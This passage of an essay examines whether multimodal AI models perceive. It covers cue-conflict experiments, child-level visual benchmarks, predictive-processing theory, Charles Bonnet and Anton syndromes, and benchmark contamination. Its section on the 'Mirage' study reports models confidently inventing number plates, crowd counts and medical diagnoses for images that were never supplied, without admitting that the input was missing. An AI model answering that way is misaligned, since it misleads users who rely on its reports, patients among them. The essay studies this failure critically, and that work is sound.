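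Barua and colleagues fitted the weights to cases in which at most one input was damaged and tested the rule on cases in which both were. It explained 80 to 86 per cent of the variation for three of the models and 69 per cent for the fourth. A rule that always follows the more confident source explained 22 to 35 percentage points less, so the less confident source must have had some influence. The weights also held up when the experimenters blacked out parts of the picture instead of blurring it. Two of the models, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V, consistently gave pictures more weight than text. On this account, much of what earlier researchers called "blind faith in text" in such models may have been a reasonable response to passages that state the answer outright, while the model has to interpret the picture.

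The two studies are compatible because their tasks differ. Blending two positions can put a marker halfway between them, but blending "grey" and "blue" can only show up in the probabilities of the answers, since no answer lies halfway. Neither study tested whether a model can tell when two cues don't belong together. A passage about a grey sky and a photograph of a blue one may well describe different days, and someone who noticed this would stop averaging them, as Körding's volunteers did when a flash and a noise were far apart.

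A written claim also differs from input from a second sense. When a model weighs a picture against a written claim, the conflict is between sight and testimony, somewhat as it is when a person looks at a kettle while being told that it is on the other side of the room. Conflicts between pictures and sounds are closer to the experiments on people.

### What happens when sound and picture disagree

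In an example from Selvakumar and colleagues, a video shows a car and a woman walking a dog. The car and the dog are silent, but an ambulance siren sounds off screen. When the model is asked to describe what it sees and hears, its description includes engine noise and barking but not the siren.

To measure this, they swapped the soundtracks of half of 500 short videos. Another model graded the descriptions, and its grades agreed well with people's. Qwen2.5-Omni, the small model they mainly studied, scored 60 per cent for describing the sounds with the original soundtrack and 23 per cent with a swapped one. But when they decoded the vectors at the positions of the sound tokens, they found words such as "drill", "horse" and "keyboard", some in Chinese. By this measure, the network had registered 61 per cent of the sounds in the swapped videos.

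They then blocked connections inside the network to find out where the information was lost. In the original videos, cutting the connection between the sound tokens and the model's output hardly affected its description of the sounds, so the model had been inferring the sounds from the picture. In the swapped videos, cutting the connection to the picture in the deeper layers improved the description of the sounds. Selvakumar and colleagues trace the problem to training, since the model's outputs closely resemble those of a model that takes images but no sound. This fits the worry about joining ready-made parts, because the network had learned to answer from pictures before it received any sound, and further training did little to change that.

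Other models have similar trouble. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) reports that when the soundtrack did not match the picture, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered questions about the picture as well as when they matched, but its accuracy on questions about the sound fell to between 1 and 4 per cent. *When Eyes and Ears Disagree* (2025) found that most models, open or commercial, could not tell that a visible object was silent.

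Trusting sight over sound can be reasonable. In ordinary conditions people do so when judging where a voice comes from, and they are usually right. The model's error is to rely on the picture even when the sound is much better evidence. If the recording contains only a siren, a picture of a dog is poor evidence that the dog is barking.

Training can make a model rely more on sound when sound and picture conflict. In *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026), a model's answers followed the sound in 43 per cent of conflicts before this training. After training on examples that covered every combination of agreement and conflict between sound and picture, the figure rose to 61 per cent, but 8 per cent of the model's outputs had become unusable. Leaving out one modality at random during training raised the figure only to 44 per cent.

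Models can also favour text over speech when the two conflict. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) gave models a recording and a text that contradicted it, and found that Gemini followed the text in 16.6 per cent of cases and GPT-4o in 23.2 per cent. When the experimenters replaced the recording with its transcript, the models followed the contradictory text in only 1.6 and 0.9 per cent of cases. Difficulty understanding the recordings does not explain this, at least for Gemini, which answered more accurately from the recordings alone than from the transcripts alone.

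The first half of premise (3) is therefore false as a general statement. Some multimodal models combine a picture and a text about the same thing, giving more weight to the more reliable one. They do this less consistently than Ernst and Banks's volunteers did, and the evidence that models combine pictures and sounds this way is much weaker. Most of the models in these experiments were small or are now outdated, so the strongest models of late 2026 may not have the same faults.

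### A robot that ignores its instructions

Cue conflicts can also reveal when a system has stopped using one of its inputs. Xie and Alanwar tested two families of models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. In some scenes, the robot could do any of ten tasks, and only the instruction specified which one. In others, each task had its own arrangement of objects, so a robot could learn to recognise the task without reading the instruction.

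They then gave the robot the instruction for a different task. In the first kind of scene, OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new instruction 97 per cent of the time. In the second kind, it did so at most 1 per cent of the time and nearly always did the task the arrangement suggested instead. It did that task as well when given gibberish as when given the proper instruction. The second family, π0.5, obeyed the new instruction in 28 per cent of these cases, did the scene's usual task in 30 per cent, and completed neither in 42 per cent.

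A person who sees and feels a block keeps using touch even when sight would be enough, but gives it less weight. OpenVLA-OFT, by contrast, had learned to drop a cue that was never needed in training. Xie and Alanwar expected the robot to drop its instructions in the same way if a new visual cue made them unnecessary, so they painted a coloured square, different for each task, on every training image. The robot never learned to use the square, because it could already tell what to do from the instructions. In both cases, what the model used from a scene depended on what it had needed to reduce its errors in training, which may not be what it needs later.

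### Counting, tracing lines and finding the odd one out

*Vision language models are blind*, published in 2024 by Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, became the standard citation for the complaint that models see pictures badly. The best models of the time often failed to count how many times two lines crossed or to say whether two circles overlapped, and they averaged less than 60 per cent accuracy on seven such tasks.

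Another study from that year, by Declan Campbell and colleagues, looked at whether models can bind a colour to a shape. Much like people, the models could find a target that differed from everything else in a single feature, such as a red shape among green ones, however many objects there were. When the target was the only red L among green Ls and red Ts, they did worse as the number of objects grew. They could not carry out the careful search that people use to find such combinations.

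These models are now more than two years old. In January 2026, *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested their successors on 388 picture puzzles of 22 kinds. The puzzles are drawn from the kind of material used to test young children and need almost no language or general knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, scored 49.7 per cent, compared with 94.1 per cent for adults. In a smaller trial with children, it was about 20 per cent behind six-year-olds.

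| Task (per cent correct) | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 kinds | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 | 14.2 |
| Count identical patterns | 92.7 | 61.4 | 25.7 | 6.7 |
| Find the different one | 87.5 | 56.3 | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Find the same one | 80.0 | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| Connect the lines | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 | 8.8 |

According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, no model scored above 20.5 per cent at counting blocks in a three-dimensional stack, while the adults tested scored perfectly. Gemini scored 83.3 per cent at following lines through crossings, and most of the other models scored zero.

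Chen and colleagues suggest that models struggle partly because they have to put what is in the picture into words. A kettle is easy to describe, but it is hard to describe which of five tangled curves leads to it. A person would follow the curve with a finger. They also had models that produce images draw the answers to some of the puzzles. These models did better than expected at tracing and at spotting differences, though not reliably.

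The models in the table are about a year old too, and spatial ability has improved since. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model receives about 20 photographs of an apartment and has to draw its floor plan. To do this well, it has to recognise the same door or window from several angles and work out how the rooms connect. Combining these views into one layout is integration within a single sense. On a scale where random plans score 0 and perfect ones 1, the top-scoring model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 0.586, the same as people. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored slightly lower, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored far lower.

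Models do less well on other recent tests. *LEVANTE-bench* (June 2026) compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 from three countries, and found that even the best models had trouble working out how an object would look when rotated. More capable models had difficulty with the same questions as children, but on several tasks it was the smaller models whose mistakes resembled those of younger children.

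In October, the company Elorian published *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), a benchmark about what people notice in a scene without trying. One question shows a row of law journals and asks whether two more books would fit on the shelf. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 said no on all three attempts. Elorian chose its published examples from questions these models got wrong, so they don't indicate how often such failures happen. Some of the official answers are also debatable. When asked which side a traveller had entered a painting from, the models answered "the lower-left side", but the official answer is the bottom edge.

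These failures show that fluent description is a poor guide to how much of a picture a model has taken in. A model can name a painting's style and period and still lose track of a line where it first crosses another. But a model that fails in these ways may still perceive pictures, just as a very short-sighted person who can't count the birds on a wire still sees the wire.

### What the vision encoder has and the model does not use

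A model may fail such a task because its encoder missed the detail or because its language model didn't use it. Stephanie Fu and colleagues tested which was happening in *Hidden in plain sight* (2025). They solved tasks such as judging which of two points in a photograph is further away directly from the vision encoder's output, without the language model. The encoders did well, but the complete models containing them did much worse, and on some tasks were close to guessing. The information was still available in the language model's deeper layers, so the adapter had not destroyed it. They concluded that the language model was failing to use it.

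The small model that missed the siren had the same problem with sound.

This matters for Burge's requirement that a perceptual state belong to the individual. If an encoder represents depth but the system's answers take no account of it, the encoder is a little like the part of a person's visual system that speeds up a response even though the person can't report seeing anything. Someone who looks only at the encoder will overestimate what the model perceives, but the model's answers alone may not show everything that better training could bring out.

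### Sensory words after training on pictures

If pictures and sound improved a model's general grasp of the sensory world, its ratings of sensory words should be closer to people's. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* tested this by having models rate 3,611 words from 0 to 5 for each of six senses, with the same instructions people had received. Across all six senses, the ratings of GPT-4o, which takes text, images, sound and video, fell within the range of ordinary human disagreement for 74 per cent of the words, compared with 83 per cent for the older GPT-4.

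The gap was largest for sight, where one might expect pictures to help most. GPT-4's sight ratings correlated with people's at 0.69, about as well as two groups of people agreed with each other, while GPT-4o's correlated at only 0.44. GPT-4o also tended to rate too many senses highly. For example, people gave "teatime" 1.3 for touch and 2.7 for taste, while GPT-4o gave it 2.9 and 4.4.

This is only limited evidence against multimodal training. The paper lists GPT-4 as taking images too, so the comparison is between a model with two modalities and one with four. OpenAI has not published how they differ in size or training, and GPT-4o may have rated the words worse for reasons unrelated to the senses. Still, a model can evidently receive pictures and sound without this improving its knowledge of which senses "teatime" involves.

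### World models and robots

Some researchers want to start from sensor data instead of adding it to a language model. They call what they hope to build a world model. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes several competing definitions of the term. For Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who founded World Labs, a world model learns the structure of space and time, including how light falls on a surface and how a garden looks from an angle no camera has captured. For LeCun, a world model should let a system predict the consequences of its actions.

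A model that generates a convincing view of the far side of a garden is closer to imagining it than perceiving it, because no signal from there has reached the model. If a model instead predicts what its camera will show after it moves, it can check the prediction against the next image.

V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped develop at Meta, shows how this can work. In training, the system receives a video with parts covered and predicts the vectors that its encoder would produce for those parts. Because it doesn't have to predict the pixels, it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. It learned from more than a million hours of video. The developers then trained it on fewer than 62 hours of video from robot arms, so that it could predict how a movement would change the scene.

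To pick up a cup, the robot receives a picture of the goal. It predicts the vectors that each of many possible movements would lead to, and makes the movement whose predicted vectors are closest to those of the goal picture. Then it takes a new picture of the scene and repeats the process. Xie and Alanwar report that robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed objects this way in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts, depending on the object, without training in either laboratory. The system's input is dense, its actions change what it receives next, and it needs no language.

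In *Humanoid Locomotion as Next Token Prediction* (2024), Ilija Radosavovic and colleagues describe a robot that walks without a camera. They trained a network much like a language model, but with sensor readings and motor commands in place of words. The readings included the angles and speeds of the robot's joints and the direction of gravity relative to its body. The network learned to predict the next reading and the next command from earlier ones. It then controlled a full-sized humanoid as it walked around San Francisco, on streets it had not been trained on. With only 27 hours of walking data, the network could also follow commands absent from the data, such as walking backwards.

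Several of the critics' objections to language models don't apply to this robot, since it has a body and a steady stream of input that depends on its own movements. But it is not obvious what it perceives. When it steps onto a slope, its ankle bends further than predicted and the direction of gravity shifts relative to its body. The network might detect only that its joints are in an unusual position and respond in a way that usually keeps it upright. Or it might combine the two readings into an estimate of how steep the ground is, and keep that estimate steady whether it is taking long steps or short ones. The robot's ability to stay upright doesn't show which of these the network does. Only the second would give it a perceptual constancy and allow it to be wrong about the street as well as about its own legs.

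## Pattern completion inside perception

The network that controls the walking robot learned by predicting its next sensor reading, much as a language model learns by predicting the next token. Critics often dismiss such prediction as mere pattern completion, which means using part of a pattern and past regularities to produce the likely rest. *Charles Bonnet Syndrome* (Reichert, Seriès and Storkey, 2013) describes a simple system that does this, the Hopfield network. Its units are either on or off, and training sets the connections between them so that the network stops changing when it reaches a stored pattern. If the network has stored the letter A and starts with only the top half, its units switch on and off until the whole letter appears.

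Human senses complete patterns too, and nobody concludes from this that people don't perceive. Anyone who objects that language models do "mere" pattern completion therefore has to explain what it lacks that human perception has.

### The blind spot, the fence and the cough

Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it, because that area has no light-sensitive cells. People don't see a hole there even with one eye shut, because the visual system fills in the area from its surroundings. In *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones*, Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues (2017) tested how much people trust what the visual system fills in. They showed 24 people two striped discs and asked which one had unbroken stripes. Some discs had a small patch in the middle with stripes running the other way, and when the patch was visible, people chose correctly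 in 98.8 per cent of trials.

In the critical trials, the middle of one disc fell in the blind spot of the only eye that received it, so both discs looked unbroken. The sensible choice was the disc outside the blind spot, because only the other one could contain an unseen patch. Instead, people preferred the filled-in disc by about 15 per cent. Two further groups showed a similar preference. When Ehinger and colleagues asked a fourth group to pick the disc with the patch, people tended to choose the one outside the blind spot.

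People are more cautious when they can tell that something is hidden. A dog behind a fence looks like one dog, not a row of slices. Psychologists call this amodal completion. In *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects*, Baykan, Mamassian and Schütz (2026) showed people short lines that were whole, had a gap in the middle or ran behind a white disc. People judged the tilt of all three about equally well. They were most confident about the whole line, and their confidence was similar for the covered line and the one with a gap.

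In hearing, completion depends on what fills the gap, because a cough could have covered a speech sound, while silence is evidence that there was none. *Phonemic restoration in Alzheimer’s disease and semantic dementia* reports that when the psychologist Richard Warren replaced a speech sound with a cough in his original experiment, listeners could not say where the missing sound had been, but they could locate a silent gap.

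This kind of completion can make people more accurate. Srinivasan, O'Neill and Patro (2026), in *Effects of Stimulus Complexity on the Phonemic Restoration Effect*, cut half of the speech out of recorded sentences, leaving two or three gaps a second. Listeners understood more words when noise filled the gaps than when the gaps were silent, although the noise carried no information about the missing words. In earlier experiments, noise helped little or not at all when the speech was badly degraded, so listeners need enough real speech to work from.

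Leonard, Baud and colleagues (2016), in *Perceptual restoration of masked speech in human cortex*, recorded the process with electrodes on the brains of patients awaiting treatment for epilepsy. They replaced the sound that distinguishes "faster" from "factor" with noise, and patients heard sometimes one word and sometimes the other. About 150 milliseconds after the noise began, activity in the auditory cortex resembled the response to whichever sound the patient reported. Activity before the noise, partly in the left frontal cortex, predicted which word they would hear. In about 76 per cent of trials, patients heard whichever word of the pair they had heard most recently. When the real sound was present, the early activity did not predict the word, presumably because the sound overrode any bias.

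### Perception as inference

In the nineteenth century, the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that perception is a kind of unconscious inference. The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz rejects this idea in the December 2026 essay *LLMs show that perception doesn’t reveal reality*, but gives a good example of what it is meant to explain. Coal in the sun sends more light to the eye than a white page indoors, but people still see the coal as black and the page as white. The visual system must therefore use more than the amount of light reaching the eye.

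Later researchers stated the idea with Bayes' rule, which combines an expectation with new evidence. Suppose that a system has to decide whether a dog in a picture has four legs or five, and that before receiving the picture it gives odds of nine to one in favour of four. The rule is

P(five | picture) / P(four | picture) = [P(five) / P(four)] × [P(picture | five) / P(picture | four)].

The last fraction, called the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the picture's evidence. The picture shows five legs. If it favours five by 20 to 1, the odds become 1/9 × 20 = 20/9, and the probability of five legs is 20/29, or about 69 per cent. A second system receives the same picture but treats it as favouring five by only 2 to 1. Its odds become 2/9, a probability of about 18 per cent. A third system receives no picture and stays at 10 per cent.

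All three systems use what they expect of dogs. Even the first is less sure of the fifth leg than the 95 per cent it would have reached from the same picture with no expectation either way. The systems differ in how much the current signal controls the result. Since log 2 / log 20 is about 0.23, the second system gives the picture only about 23 per cent of the weight it should, in the sense of "weight" that Barua and colleagues used for models that take images and text. The second and third systems would both answer "four", so an experimenter has to change or remove the picture to tell them apart.

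A result is mere pattern completion with respect to some property if it would have been the same even if that property, and any signal from it, had been different. The definition applies to one property at a time. Someone looking at a disc in Ehinger and colleagues' experiment perceives the stripes near its edge but merely completes the middle, because a patch there would have made no difference to what she saw. Similarly, a language model that describes a photograph might perceive the dog but merely complete its legs.

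Sometimes the signal should have only weak control over the answer. A picture taken in thick fog might favour five legs by only 2 to 1, and then 18 per cent would be the right answer. Odds of 9 to 1 against also greatly overstate how common five-legged dogs are. With odds of 1,000 to 1 against, evidence of 20 to 1 would raise the probability to only about 2 per cent. A system goes wrong when it keeps to its expectation even though the signal is clear enough to overturn it.

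### Predictive processing and "controlled hallucination"

The best-known recent theory of this kind is predictive processing. In *Whatever next?* (2013), the philosopher Andy Clark describes brains as prediction machines that constantly try to match incoming signals with their expectations. Higher levels of the brain predict the activity of lower levels, and the mismatch, called the prediction error, drives corrections. In *The self-evidencing brain*, the philosopher Jakob Hohwy works out what would follow if the brain did nothing but reduce this error.

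If an expectation takes the place of touch, the rule for combining sight and touch also gives the size of the correction. Suppose the cook expects the block to be 50 millimetres tall and it looks 55. With the same standard deviations as before, sight gets a weight of 0.8, so the prediction error of 5 millimetres raises her estimate to 54. If dim light increases the standard deviation of sight to 4, its weight falls to 0.2 and her estimate rises only to 51.

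Brains seem to predict their input and compare it with those predictions. In *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses over occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects*, Solyga, Zelechowski and Keller (2026) measured electrical activity at the back of the head in people who were moving freely. When what people saw stopped matching their own movements, the response was stronger than the usual response to an odd stimulus in a repetitive series. This supports the idea that the brain checks its input against predictions, but doesn't show that all perception works this way.

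Kiefer (2017), in *Literal Perceptual Inference*, argues that perception is literally inference, in a minimal sense of the word. The automatic processes that Burge describes do not require the frog to reason about flies. The calculation about the dog does not settle whether perception is literally inference. It describes how strongly expectation and signal affect the result, and a system can behave that way without representing any odds.

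In Scientific American's *The Neuroscience of Reality*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth calls perceptions the brain's "best guesses" about a hidden world. He also popularised calling perception a "controlled hallucination", a phrase that Closer To Truth's *Seth's Beast Machine Theory* traces to a 1990s seminar by Ramesh Jain. The philosopher Evan Thompson objects in *Reality is not a controlled hallucination* that perception belongs to the whole animal in its surroundings. He compares placing it inside the brain to thinking that flying happens inside a bird's wings. He also finds the theory circular, because the brain that supposedly produces the hallucination is part of the world it hallucinates.

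Jan Westerhoff, in *"Reality is a controlled hallucination" is not incoherent*, replies that the theory is coherent if one treats scientific theories as models for intervening in the world and not as descriptions of it. That is a large concession to make to defend a slogan. One can accept that the brain guesses and checks its guesses against sensory data without concluding that the kettle is a hallucination. The word "controlled" matters most for the comparison with language models.

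### Seeing things after losing sight

If perception depends on the present signal to keep expectation in check, it should go wrong in characteristic ways when that signal weakens. Charles Bonnet syndrome seems to be an example. *Beyond Hyperexcitability* (Altieri and Battaglini, 2026) recounts how the Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet described it in 1760. After cataract surgery, his 89-year-old grandfather, Charles Lullin, began to see men, women, birds and buildings that were not there. Lullin knew they were not real, as people with the syndrome usually do. About one in ten patients with eye disease have such visions, and the figures in them often look sharper than the real objects around them.

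Healthy people can have similar experiences. *A neuroplastic deafferentation hypothesis for bipolar disorder* describes an experiment in which 13 people with normal sight wore blindfolds for five days. Ten of them had visual hallucinations, ranging from spots of light to faces and landscapes. The hallucinations mostly began within the first day.

Vin, Galbraith and colleagues (2026), in *Compensatory hallucinogenesis across three neuropsychiatric disorders*, explain the syndrome in Bayesian terms. As the signal from the eyes gets worse, the brain relies more on its expectations, as the cook did in dim light. The visions usually stop if surgery restores a patient's sight. They also tend to ease when patients shut their eyes, which would be surprising if a lack of input were the whole cause. One suggestion is that shutting the eyes makes the brain certain that no signal is coming. Shut eyes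 would then be like the silent gap in a sentence, and damaged eyes like the cough. But this doesn't easily explain the blindfolded volunteers, who also had no visual signal to misread.

The Bayesian explanation is also incomplete because expectations should favour what is likely, yet patients often see strange creatures or people in elaborate costumes. Reichert and colleagues propose a mechanism that does not require patients to expect such things. They trained a deep Boltzmann machine, a relative of the Hopfield network that can generate patterns as well as recognise them, on simple black-and-white images. They then degraded or removed its input. Each unit became more excitable to restore its normal level of activity, as nerve cells do. After a delay, the network began to form internal patterns like those that real images had produced. Many patients report a similar delay between losing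 their sight and having their first vision. But the mechanism does not explain why most people with poor sight never have visions, and Altieri and Battaglini conclude that loss of input is necessary for the syndrome but not sufficient.

By the definition above, Lullin's visitors were mere pattern completion, because they would have looked the same whether or not anyone was in the room. But a change in the signal can sometimes end a vision. Some patients do this by turning on a light, walking up to the figure or looking straight at it.

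### Denying blindness

People with Anton syndrome have the opposite problem. Damage to the visual areas of the brain has left them blind or nearly so, but they insist they can see. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 61-year-old man who could recognise objects by touch but not by sight. On his fifth day in hospital, he knew his name, where he was and what month it was. He said he could see, but when a doctor held up a pair of scissors, he reported a white coat. On another occasion he misidentified a watch and, when corrected, insisted he had been right.

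*Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects but denied any loss of sight. When the doctor asked about his tie, she answered quickly and wrongly. She still felt for the cutlery on her tray and accepted help with her meals, so she made more allowance for her blindness in what she did than in what she said.

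Researchers disagree about the cause. Gabriel Anton, the neuropsychiatrist for whom the syndrome is named, thought that the damage cuts the visual areas off from the speech areas, which then produce a made-up answer. Another proposal is that undamaged parts of the visual system send false signals to whatever monitors sight. Ferreira and colleagues favour a third account, in which the brain fails to detect the gap between the vision it expects and the vision it has. Blindness alone does not produce the denial. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* describes a man who could detect only light after his first strokes but did not deny his loss of sight. He developed Anton syndrome after another stroke five years later.

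Under either proposal, the woman's answer about the tie did not depend on the tie itself. If Anton was right, her answer was a sentence that suited the question rather than a distorted percept, which makes it the closest human parallel to a language model describing a picture it never received. If the second proposal is right, she may have had some kind of visual experience, and her case was more like Lullin's.

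Lullin and the woman both described things that no signal supported, but only Lullin realised it. A system's ability to tell whether it is receiving a signal is therefore separate from how well it uses one.

### A brain without an inner picture

Predictive processing assumes that the brain predicts using an internal model of the world. Barenholtz disagrees, and uses language models to explain why. In his view, a language model stores no facts and no model of the world. It produces one word, feeds it back in and produces the next. He thinks the brain works similarly, using each experience and action to generate the next. For example, how far away a door looks is a cue for getting through it, not part of an inner picture of the room.

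Barenholtz's main argument is that brains exist to produce useful behaviour, and that if the senses supply enough information to reconstruct the world, the brain could use that information to act directly, without first building an internal model. He quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wrote that "the world is its own best model". His earlier essay, *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, makes a similar case about language, arguing that words can generate further words without being grounded in anything outside them. *How Do I Know What to Say Next?* (2026) points out that he does not claim the brain is literally a language model.

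Some of his evidence is weak. A summary of his lecture *LLMs and the Brain* mentions recurrent loops in the cortex and the way earlier words can influence people who do not remember them. These findings show that the recent past affects what the brain does next, which would also be true of a brain with a model of the world.

Barenholtz knows that researchers have found what look like world models in networks. For example, they have recovered the latitude and longitude of cities from the activity of language models. Reading a quantity out of a network doesn't show that the network uses it, but some experiments have tested whether it does. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that its activity encoded which pieces were on which squares. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the network's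 predictions shifted towards moves that were legal in the new position. Similarly, removing Claude's character count spoiled its line breaks.

The Othello network is also an answer to Barenholtz's question about why a system would build a stand-in. The list of moves contains all the information needed to work out the next legal move, and training rewarded only predicting it. The network formed a representation of the board anyway, presumably because this helped it predict. The result shows that a system can generate the next step and also have an internal model. It does not show how complete a language model's representations of kitchens are, because a board with 64 squares is a much simpler world than a kitchen.

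The evidence from brains is similar. Reichert and colleagues take Charles Bonnet syndrome as support for an internal model, because the brain can produce whole scenes with little input. Barenholtz could reply that a system that only generates next steps would also keep generating when its input failed. A 1990 experiment by Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome is harder for him to explain. Monkeys watched moving dots and reported the direction of movement. When the experimenters stimulated nerve cells that normally respond to one direction, the monkeys reported that direction more often. The monkeys evidently used the activity of these cells as information about the dots' direction.

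Barenholtz might call that activity a cue for action too. But a cue that carries information about the distance to a door, guides someone's steps and can be wrong is an internal representation in the sense that matters for perception. The remaining disagreement is about whether the brain has one estimate of the distance that serves many purposes or a separate link from the senses to each action. A shared estimate has the advantage that the cook can use the height of a kettle to reach for it, describe it or judge whether it will fit in a cupboard, even one she has never used before.

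If Barenholtz is right, the lack of an inner picture is no reason to deny that language models perceive, since people have none either. But the present signal would still matter just as much. Someone who crosses a lit room with her eyes open relies on light from the door, so she can see whether it is shut. In the dark, she relies on memory and will walk into the door if somebody has shut it since she last saw it.

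## Tests that separate perceiving from guessing

A model that accurately describes a kitchen in a picture may be using the picture, or it may only be guessing from what kitchens are usually like. To find out which, experimenters can remove the picture, change what it shows, or trace and alter its effects inside the network. Removing the picture is the easiest test, but it provides the weakest evidence.

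### Taking the picture away

A model that perceives a picture should answer differently when there is no picture, preferably by pointing out that it is missing. *Mirage*, a Stanford study by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), tested this with 200 questions, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and no images. The questions covered 20 subjects, from X-rays to satellite views, with ten questions on each. GPT-5 classified a reply as a mirage answer if it neither mentioned the missing image nor showed any uncertainty.

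The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave mirage answers more than 60 per cent of the time on average. The University of Virginia's *mirage lesson plan* puts Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate at about 90 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and gave a count of 98 people in a crowd. Asked about the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

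The rate of mirage answers depends heavily on the prompt's wording. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90 and 100 per cent for most models. Mirage answers were less common in the companies' own chat apps, until the researchers added a false line saying that the message had one attachment. They used the same line when they asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. The model named diseases far more often than it reported that everything was normal. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* describes a separate test in which models made up a diagnosis only 18 per cent of the time. The made-up diagnoses varied with the patient's age, gender and race.

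A mirage answer is much like the blind woman's answer about her doctor's tie. But she was always blind, while these models may well use the images they do receive. Measuring how much the images contribute requires comparing a model's answers with and without them.

Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models on six widely used benchmarks, with and without the images. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them, and called the result the mirage score. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy when the images were missing.

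One of the benchmarks, MicroVQA, has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 456 of them correctly without the images, or 43.8 per cent, and 61.5 per cent with them, which gives a mirage score of 0.71. But each question has five options, so random guessing would already get 20 per cent right. Subtracting that from both figures gives

(43.8 − 20) / (61.5 − 20) = 23.8 / 41.5 ≈ 0.57.

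So a little over half of GPT-5.1's above-chance accuracy did not require the images. Correcting for chance matters even more for VQA-RAD, which consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. Random guessing would get half of them right, so a model that scored 70 per cent with the scans would have a mirage score of about 0.71 even if the questions contained no clues.

The prompts for most of these benchmarks also required the models to choose an answer and named the benchmark. Naming the benchmark was enough to raise Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy. These scores therefore show how easy the questions are to guess, but they are weak evidence of how readily a model makes things up.

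To see how far guessing could go, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. This is better evidence of a problem with the benchmark than of a problem with the multimodal models, because the winning model could not take images at all and its score doesn't measure how other models process them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, instead takes the result as a sign that "something is deeply wrong" with the multimodal models' grasp of images.

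When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and that it should make its best guess, it scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when it answered as if it had an image. They suggest that a model answering as if it had an image draws on hidden patterns in the questions that it does not use when it openly guesses. That is possible, but they also asked the model to explain its choice when they told it to guess, and small changes in wording affect these scores in other ways too. Whatever the cause, a benchmark designer who tries to find the questions that don't need an image by telling a model to guess will miss some of them.

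### What cleaning a benchmark removes

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for removing guessable questions. Every model being compared takes the benchmark without images, and the researchers drop each question that any model answers correctly. With GPT-5.1 and two Gemini models, this cut MicroVQA from 1,042 questions to 240. When given the images, GPT-5.1 answered only 15.4 per cent of the remaining questions correctly, which is below chance.

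This does not mean that the images misled it. B-Clean cannot distinguish a question that gives away its answer from one that a model answered correctly by luck. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on about 49 per cent of the questions (1 − 0.8³). The method would therefore discard about half of a benchmark even if none of its questions gave away the answer.

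It also leaves only questions on which every model's blind guess was wrong. A model that repeats its blind guess when it receives the image will therefore be wrong on these questions, while on an ordinary test a repeated guess would be right one time in five. If a model uses the image to answer 15 per cent of the questions correctly and repeats its blind guess on the rest, it will score 32 per cent on a full benchmark without clues and 15 per cent on the cleaned version. Some of the shortfall could also be bad luck, since random guessing would score as low as GPT-5.1 about one time in twenty.

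The published figures suggest that the cleaning removed many questions on which images helped. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 questions correctly with images, but only 37 of these survived. Of the 604 that did not, at most 456 were questions it had also answered correctly without images. It had missed at least 148 of them, and B-Clean dropped these only because another model had got them right. (Some of the 148 may have been lucky second guesses.)

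*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a less wasteful method for legal questions. A model receives the four answer options eight times, in random order and without the question. The researchers reject the item if the model picks the right answer at least five times, which random guessing would do in only 2.7 per cent of cases. They report results only for models that took no part in the selection.

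Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images. They treat B-Clean scores only as a way to compare the models used in the cleaning, and they say they have not identified what inside a model produces a mirage.

### Blurred labels and wrong pictures

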